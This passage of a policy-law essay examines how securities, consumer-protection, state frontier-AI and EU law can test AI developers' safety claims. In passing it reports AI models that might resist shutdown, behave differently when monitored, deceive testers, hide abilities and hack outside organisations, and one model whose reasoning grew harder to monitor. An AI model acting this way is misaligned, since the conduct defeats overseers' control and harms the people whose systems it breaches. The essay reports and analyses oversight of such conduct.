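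The section on risks is unusually long, at about 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). A month before the public filing, The Straits Times reported that the planned prospectus included warnings that models might resist shutdown, that their awareness of monitoring makes them harder to assess, and that the returns on safety spending are unclear (*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026).

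These warnings are nearly the opposite of the claims in a system card. A company gains legal protection by telling investors what could go wrong, so it has little reason to play down a risk. A warning that something "could" happen is hard to prove false, but it can still mislead if the event has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data as a possibility after a serious case had occurred. A developer that warned its safeguards "may fail" when it already knew that users had broken them could face the same argument.

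Despite the length of the warnings, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but makes other measures to slow AI development depend on the rest of the industry. SEC staff may have asked about some of this, but no comments on the filing appear to be public. The registration had not taken effect when Anthropic announced it (Anthropic, 2026), and the waiting period starts only when it does.

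### Safety claims that investors care about

All these rules require a statement to be material, which for a company's filings means important to a reasonable investor. A safety claim can meet this test. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018, Boeing called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although an internal review had already identified a safety problem. The SEC charged Boeing with misleading investors negligently rather than intentionally, and Boeing paid $200 million in 2022. A false claim about AI safeguards could likewise matter to investors if the truth would drive away customers or lead a government to block a release.

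Securities law is difficult to rely on for public safety because investors and the public can lose very different amounts. When an event is uncertain, courts consider its likelihood and how much it would affect the company. Suppose a weak safeguard creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people and bankrupts the developer. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, but a shareholder's expected loss is only 0.01% of her investment a year, which she might reasonably ignore. If the share price never falls, she also can't recover damages under section 11, even if the safety claim was false.

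Courts often dismiss phrases such as "committed to safety" as too vague for investors to rely on, but a figure such as 99% is specific enough to sue over. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the developer to keep the figure out of its prospectus, and investors could not then use section 11 to challenge that figure.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to keep materiality as the basis for AI disclosure and favours the "minimum effective dose of regulation", according to Gunderson Dettmer (2026). Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, also prefer disclosure of material impacts to disclosure of "abstract capabilities", but they want Congress to make large private companies report as well. Disclosure of impacts would be less useful for claims about biological weapons, where the aim is to learn about a capability before it has any impact. Chakravorti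 (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, covering the risks to everyone other than investors.

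## Consumer-protection and frontier AI law applied to American AI companies

American officials can already challenge what AI companies say about their products, mostly under consumer laws that apply to any business. The FTC and the Texas attorney general have acted against smaller AI firms over accuracy figures, and in October 2026 the FTC and eight states turned to frontier developers. Since January 2026, a California law has also banned false statements about catastrophic AI risk. However, no official is known to have used these laws to make a frontier developer substantiate a specific claim about dangerous capabilities.

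### Three cases about accuracy figures

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* reports that the company took the model behind the tool from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The model's makers had trained it on academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. In the makers' own tests, the model recognised only 53.2% of AI-generated text from non-academic sources. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the company had no reliable evidence for the 98% figure when it made the claim.

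The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which ended the case in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has adequate evidence each time it makes them. Workado must keep its test protocols, test data, any statistical analysis, and records of how it kept training data out of the tests. It must also keep any study or complaint that casts doubt on a claim, and be able to explain why the test data resembles what customers will submit. These requirements could almost serve as a checklist for an AI developer's test records. If FTC staff ask for the records, Workado must provide them within ten days. The company also had to email its customers that the FTC "says we didn’t have proof". The order lasts 20 years and requires no payment.

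The order does not give the public access to the evidence. The FTC had earlier described the settlement as requiring Workado to post a summary of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order has no section requiring this, though one of its definitions still refers to one. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that Workado already had to have sufficient evidence for its claims.

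IntelliVision makes facial recognition software that people use to access home security systems. The company said that the software was among the most accurate on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had trained it on images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of those images. Ferguson (2024) pointed out in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the software did not rank among the hundred best in tests by a federal standards agency.

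IntelliVision also said that no one could fool its software with a photo or a video. The FTC objected that the company had too little evidence for such a categorical claim about a safeguard, and it could do so without showing that anyone had fooled the software. An official could use the same argument against an AI developer that called its filters unbreakable. The settlement, explained in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), requires the company to have reliable tests before making such claims again and to record any information that contradicts the results. Each later violation could cost it up to $51,744.

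Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, wrote separately about the word "bias". People disagree about what makes software unbiased, and he did not want the FTC to choose a definition. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so in his view the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. One was that the software had equal error rates across races and sexes, and it did not.

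Under this principle, the hypothetical AI developer would need evidence for every reasonable interpretation of "no meaningful help" to novices if it did not specify which it meant. The phrase could mean no help beyond what a search engine gives, no help that a test of twelve people could detect, or no help with any step of making a weapon. The developer could avoid much of this burden by defining the phrase, which would also make the claim easier to check.

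Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that summarises hospital patients' records. It told hospitals that the software's rate of severe "hallucinations", or false statements by the AI, was below one in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals gave it patients' data. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement over claims he considered inaccurate. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces must either define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculates it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.

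To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. Texas did not publish a competing figure. Its press release, as quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, called the claims "likely inaccurate". Pieces paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It added that no industry-wide system exists for classifying these errors by severity. If that is true, the company decided for itself which errors counted as severe.

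Under the Texas terms, the hypothetical developer that claims its safeguards block 99% of hazardous biology requests would have to disclose what it counted as hazardous, what it counted as blocked, and how it chose the requests it tested. An outside researcher could then judge whether the test was hard without seeing the requests.

Officials had unusually good evidence in the two FTC cases because the makers of Workado's model had already tested it and a federal agency had ranked IntelliVision's software against its rivals. No equivalent public ranking compares how much AI models help novices make weapons, so an official would depend much more on the developer's own files.

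In 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement about the accuracy of AI outputs. The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its co-signatories asked the agency to withdraw it. They argued that it would violate free speech by making the FTC the judge of which outputs are accurate enough, exceed the agency's powers, and be vague enough to let officials put improper pressure on developers. Most of these objections do not apply to a challenge over a company's factual claims about its own product, and the groups say they want the FTC to police genuine deception. An official would find it much harder to defend a challenge to a model's answers on a disputed subject.

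### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI developers and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House the day before, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). The FTC had opened the investigation that summer, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

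On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The incidents included unreleased models hacking websites or behaving deceptively in tests. The FTC also planned to compel top executives to answer questions and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

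OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", while the first reports included no statement from Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The FTC does not appear to have announced any findings or charges since, or to have said whether METR has received a demand, but such silence is normal for the agency.

METR's records could be valuable because an evaluator may have its own copy of test results that a developer described selectively, and it can say which tests it asked to run and which the developer allowed. But fewer organisations may want to do outside testing if it leads to a federal investigation. The FTC could reduce this risk by saying whether it regards METR as a witness or a suspect, which is unclear from the public reports.

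Consumer law also fits some of these incidents poorly. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter that affects their choices. The agency normally presumes that safety claims affect those choices. That presumption is easy to accept when the customer is the person at risk, as with a chatbot that gives medical advice. But someone who pays for help with spreadsheets may not care, when choosing a model, how much it would help a stranger make a pathogen. A business customer who could be blamed for misuse might care more.

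The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if the company has made no false claim. It must show that the practice caused consumers substantial injury, that they could not reasonably have avoided it, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. An unreleased model that broke into a website may have injured the site's owner and users. An unfairness case could therefore suit some incidents better than a deception case, without anyone having to decide whether a sentence in a system card was true.

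### Why a broad demand is different from a challenge

An FTC civil investigative demand must describe the conduct under investigation, but it need not identify a disputed claim. If a company withholds documents, the FTC can ask a court to order it to comply. A company that produces everything has complied even if its evidence is poor, and the FTC must then decide which claims to attack and build a case. In a challenge to one claim, the company would face a consequence for poor evidence, such as having to withdraw the claim.

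The hypothetical developer might answer a 50-page demand with hundreds of thousands of documents. Its study of twelve novices would be among them, perhaps under an internal project name, and an investigator might take months to realise that the study was the only evidence for the public claim. A narrow demand would be limited to the evidence behind the sentence "gives novices no meaningful help", the model version it covers and any contrary results. The investigator would probably find the weakness within a day of receiving the study.

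But a broad demand can uncover problems that nobody outside the company knew to ask about. The developer's own staff might have reported that users had defeated the biology filters, without the company ever disclosing it. A challenger who asked only about the 99% figure could miss this, particularly if the developer had measured that figure honestly before the problem arose. Broad demands also reach companies that make few public claims. Executives' testimony could help check claims about company practice, such as whether OpenAI paused work on a model.

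Officials could use the two methods one after the other. The marketing material the FTC has requested will contain specific claims, and the agency could then ask each company to identify its evidence for the most important ones. Ferguson also co-chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which in October told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. Investigators could use those reports to decide which safety claims to question first. The public would benefit little while the companies' answers remained confidential.

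### Eight states against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either aided suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, according to Tech Policy Press's October 2026 article "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI". Florida had filed its own suit in June. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

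A state generally has to prove that the company made a claim likely to mislead ordinary consumers and that the claim mattered to them. Many state laws don't require the state to show that a particular customer relied on the claim. Other requirements vary by state. Arkansas, one of the eight, prohibits "knowingly" making a false representation about the characteristics of a service, so under that provision its lawyers would need evidence of what OpenAI knew. They would probably look first at internal test results and warnings from staff.

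The states' main difficulty may be that "safe" can mean many things. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable parent would take it to mean that the chatbot never gives a harmful answer. The states would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI described a specific protection, such as a response to signs of suicidal thinking, and that this protection often failed. In its reply, OpenAI made a more specific claim than "safe" when it called its protections "industry-leading". That compares them with competitors' protections, as IntelliVision's accuracy claim did, although a court might dismiss it as a boast.

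These cases also have evidence that a dispute about biological weapons would probably lack. Families can produce the conversations that preceded a death or an injury, and OpenAI presumably has records of many more. The states still need to connect those conversations to what OpenAI told the public, because even a terrible answer does not show how often such answers occur. If their lawsuits survive any motion to dismiss, the states can demand OpenAI's documents and question its staff. That would give them more power than a private critic of a system card has, but a court may take years to reach a decision, and ChatGPT's safeguards will have changed many times by then.

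### California's ban on false safety statements

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, deals much more directly with what system cards cover. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has extra rules for "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue is above $500 million. A dangerous model trained with fewer operations falls outside the definition, regardless of what its developer says about it.

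California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report on each new model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviours, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not set a standard for either the assessments or the framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

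SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law would probably cover both of the hypothetical developer's claims, whether or not a system card counts as an advertisement, because one claim concerns help with weapons and the other a safeguard against it.

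Late amendments weakened the ban by exempting statements that were both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believed that the model gave novices no meaningful help, but had never tested this, would meet only the first condition. The study of twelve novices is a harder case. Its designers may have been honest, and the developer could argue that no accepted method existed, but a careful scientist would not have drawn such a broad conclusion from it. The statement "Our small study found no difference" would be much easier to defend as reasonable.

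The exception therefore makes the quality of the developer's evidence relevant, as the FTC's reasonable-basis rule does, but only after California shows that the statement was false or misleading. The state could try to argue that a confident claim misleads readers about how much evidence supports it. If the state succeeded, the developer might have to prove good faith and reasonableness, because California courts usually put the burden of proving an exception on the side that relies on it. No court appears to have decided this under SB 53.

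The same amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which also applies to other violations of the law and depends on the severity of the offence, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, giving the attorney general an outside assessment to compare with a developer's claims.

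SB 53 has no procedure for demanding the evidence behind a statement, but it gives the attorney general some help in finding it. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This preserves the full document but not necessarily the test logs behind it. The law also protects employees who assess safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and such an employee might know that a published result left out the worst tests. The attorney general can also use general investigative powers and, if the statement is advertising, section 17508, which lets the state demand the facts behind a claim.

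### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. The version the Future of Privacy Forum compared with SB 53 would have set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". An official could have used that ban to contest a model's safety even if the developer had made no claims about its safety.

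Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban on release. The main differences that remain concern enforcement:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
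| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |

New York's attorney general can sue over false statements as well as missing reports. The higher penalty for later violations gives a developer somewhat more reason to correct a claim after losing once. The new office may matter more in the long run because it belongs to a department that already supervises banks and insurers and is used to reading companies' confidential records, whereas California's emergency services office mainly handles disasters. The New York office's staff could learn which developers' reports deserve scrutiny.

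### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, Fortune reported that month. OpenAI had treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If that is right, OpenAI broke its own published rules, which SB 53 requires it to follow, and may have misled the public by suggesting it had followed them.

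OpenAI denied violating the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It said indirect tests and the judgment of its internal experts showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. The Midas Project disputed that the wording was ambiguous.

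The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action appears to have followed. Prosecutors often have good reasons for saying nothing, but their silence means the public cannot tell whether an official ever asked for OpenAI's evidence, even though an outside group had identified a specific commitment, model and date.

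The Midas Project needed almost no secret information to make its allegation, because it could compare OpenAI's published framework with the published system card. A regulator could have narrowed the dispute by asking OpenAI for documents showing how it interpreted the framework before the release, and for the tests behind its conclusion about the model's ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if a memo from before the release gave the same interpretation than if that interpretation first appeared after the complaint.

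Ferguson's approach to "zero bias" would also have been useful in SB 53. If a company publishes an ambiguous commitment and the public can reasonably read it as requiring a safeguard, the company would have to justify its conduct on that reading too. The law does not explicitly adopt this rule, so a developer can write a vague framework and choose the most convenient interpretation when someone complains.

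### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits that included Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's article that month, "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development", reports that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

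The nonprofits must first prove that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. They may be able to do so without having bought anything. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation could count as a loss the staff time it diverted to countering a practice that threatened its mission, as long as the work was not just preparation for the lawsuit. Public Citizen and the others would need records of such work and evidence that these five companies caused it.

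The nonprofits must also show that developing the models is unfair, and California courts disagree about how to test for unfairness. Some weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness, while others require the plaintiff to connect the practice to a policy the legislature has adopted. Under the first test, the nonprofits would need evidence of how likely a catastrophe is and how much a halt would reduce that likelihood, and the companies would point to the benefits of AI in medicine and elsewhere. Under the second, the nonprofits could cite SB 53 as evidence of a state policy of preventing catastrophic risks. The companies would answer that the legislature chose to require reports and honest statements, and left companies free to develop the models.

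The leaders' warnings help the nonprofits because a company can't easily dismiss its own chief executive as uninformed. But a warning that future AI might threaten humanity doesn't show that a particular model or training run is dangerous enough for a court to stop it. The nonprofits would need expert witnesses and internal test results to show that. They could request the test results if the case survives the companies' initial motions to dismiss.

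The companies may also defend themselves by citing the claims in their system cards about limited capabilities and strong safeguards. The nonprofits could then ask for the evidence behind those claims, even though the suit began with the companies' warnings. Under *King Bio*, however, the nonprofits would still bear the burden of proof.

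## European demands for information and presumptions in court

The European Union gives both a regulator and injured people ways to obtain an AI developer's evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court order a company to disclose evidence and requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Both laws could expose weak evidence behind a system card, though neither deals directly with the card's wording.

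### What the AI Act requires

The developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these harms include biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

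The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to substantiate the argument, and the model stays in the category if the Commission is not convinced. The EU therefore already makes developers prove something close to an absence claim on this one question.

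Unlike California's SB 53, these provisions do not ban misleading public statements about catastrophic risk. If the Commission doubted the hypothetical developer's claim about novices, it would have to ask whether the developer had assessed biological risk properly. It could ask the same of a developer that had published no claim.

### From a complaint to a fine

A dispute could pass through six steps, although the Commission can start at the third. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

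| Step | Who can start it | What they must show | If the developer refuses or answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint (Article 89) | A company that builds a product on the model | The facts, the rule it thinks the developer broke, and why | Nothing, until the Commission sends a request |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the stricter category | Nothing, until the Commission sends a request |
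| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission, sometimes at the panel's request | That it needs the information to assess compliance, or that the panel needs it for its work | Possible fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | That the information it has is insufficient, or that it is investigating a systemic risk | Possible fine for withholding access |
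| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission | For measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern | Possible fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | An intentional or negligent breach | The developer can appeal to the EU courts |

Only "downstream providers" can complain under Article 89, such as a company that sells hospital software built on the invented developer's model. The company doesn't have to prove its case at this stage, but it may be reluctant to complain because it relies on the developer for its product. A biologist who merely doubts the system card has no such right. The Commission has an online tool that lets anyone report AI systems the AI Office supervises, and another that lets people who work with developers report violations securely. The biologist might be able to use the first tool to complain about a chatbot if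 the same company makes both the chatbot and its model.

She could also take her evidence to the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, require at least a simple majority to issue an alert. This is a sensible filter, because experts can recognise a serious doubt without seeing the developer's files. The virologist's memo and a dozen hazardous requests that the model answered might give them enough reason to suspect a risk. Even if the panel issues an alert, the Commission can decide not to act.

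Under Article 91, the Commission's request must state its purpose, the information requested, the deadline and the possible fines. It could be as narrow as "the study behind this sentence, and any results that contradict it". A developer that sent only its favourable tests would risk a fine for an incomplete answer, but handing over its study of twelve novices would comply with the request, however weak the study was. The Commission would then have to decide whether the study met the developer's duties under Article 55.

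### Testing the model without the developer's limits

If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself, with far better access than any outside challenger. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows the Office to demand source code, model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

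These powers address two problems that an outsider with an ordinary account can't solve. A developer could not easily flag the official testers as suspicious users and give them a stricter model. Testers with the weights could also train the model not to refuse, then find out what information about pathogens it can provide. They would still need a laboratory study to learn whether that information helps novices.

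The AI Office can appoint outside experts for this work. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is reasonable and doesn't automatically disqualify experts with such contracts, but it may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, who often work under contract to developers.

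### Measures, fines and the burden of proof

The Commission can ask a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. After the summer's security incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

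In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it finds a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious damage. American pesticide makers, by contrast, could generally keep selling during a review. But the urgency test is strict, and the Commission would probably struggle to meet it with only a weak study and a critical memo as evidence.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. It has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation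 restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

Under general principles of EU law, the Commission must prove any breach it wants to punish. However, the procedural regulation puts a burden on developers who claim secrecy. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify, document by document, why information is confidential, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company doesn't answer. This is close to a small-scale challenge procedure, but it applies to claims of secrecy rather than safety, and the public has no general right to see the file.

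### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires signatories to prepare much of the evidence before anyone asks for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards before release. They must also define tiers of risk, justify which risks they will accept, and leave a safety margin in case tests have missed a capability. They must keep their records for at least ten years. If the invented developer had signed, its study of twelve novices should appear in its report, and an official could compare that report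 with the developer's public statements.

Signatories to the Code also agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safety restrictions, unless an equally safe model is otherwise available. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. An evaluator with this access could collect much better evidence for a challenge than an ordinary subscriber could.

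Signing the Code does not prove that a developer complies with the Act. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes the Code as creating a "presumption of compliance", but the Act reserves its presumption of conformity for official European technical standards. A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A developer that follows neither the Code nor such a standard has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

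The Future of Life Institute notes that developers have more time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### The requests since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

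On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, but did not name them, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Regnier said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. Probably fewer than 30 companies had to explain their safety work. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had told Euractiv that certain developers of the most advanced models had received safety requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the requests to more than 30 companies as a separate set about copyright. Virkkunen also said the Commission had not written to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some.

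On safety, Virkkunen asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October she added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). These questions mainly concern company practice and safeguards. Nothing public suggests that the Commission has asked any developer to support a particular sentence in a system card.

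In October, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information about their models' break-ins at outside organisations during tests that summer. An OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

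A Commission spokesperson has since confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic replied and that officials are assessing the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission has not announced any fines.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to reply, according to Euractiv. This resembles EU competition law, where a company can decline to answer a "simple" request but faces a fine if it ignores a formal decision. A developer could gain time by ignoring the first request, but it would also draw attention to itself.

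Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents at all, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could cite a recital under which developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, but lawyers could answer that a recital cannot override an exemption. This problem would mostly not arise for a model already on sale, so the invented developer could not easily use the exemption to protect its claim about the safeguards its customers rely on.

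### Developers' own definitions of safety

Even with full access, the AI Office may end up checking developers against standards the developers wrote. Martino Lena argues that developers decide what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that the Code lets them present these judgments as technical facts. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers in a capability test. She considers the decision defensible, but points out that it reflects a preference for overestimating danger rather than missing it, and that OpenAI did not have to identify it as a choice.

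Her second example has larger consequences. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment (roughly, its tendency to do what its makers intend) as the main safeguard. More tests would not settle whether that loss of monitoring was acceptable. Her third example is Anthropic, which did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later committed to having outside evaluators inside the company.

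Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers have to make such judgments. Each developer would record what it decided at each point and why. The AI Office could compare the answers and question the outliers without setting a single standard for everyone.

The proposal would make a challenge much easier to target. If every developer had to state what it meant by "meaningful help", an official could see that one of them had chosen an unusually lenient meaning, but would have no guidance on what to do about it. Her criticism applies better to the paperwork than to Article 92, because evaluators who run their own tests can choose their own tasks and thresholds. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Those teams would see more of the developers' decisions as they are made, but they would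 also need an agreed way of judging those decisions.

### Disclosure and presumptions in product liability

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, gives people who have suffered harm rights to evidence. It replaces a 1985 law and makes explicit that software, including AI, is a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, so a safety claim on a sales page could raise the standard the product has to meet.

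The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 9 helps her by requiring a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence if she asks for it and has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also tell the company to present the evidence in a form she can understand, which would be useful against a developer that handed over thousands of raw test logs. The company can obtain evidence from her in the same way.

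Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or reasonably foreseeable use

Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, especially for technical reasons, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes them. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

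Suppose a patient in Munich asks the invented developer's chatbot how much of a painkiller she can safely take with her kidney disease. The developer's sales page advertises reliable answers about medicines. The chatbot recommends three times the safe dose, she follows the advice, and her kidneys fail. She has the conversation and her medical records, but she can't inspect the model, and the developer has since replaced it.

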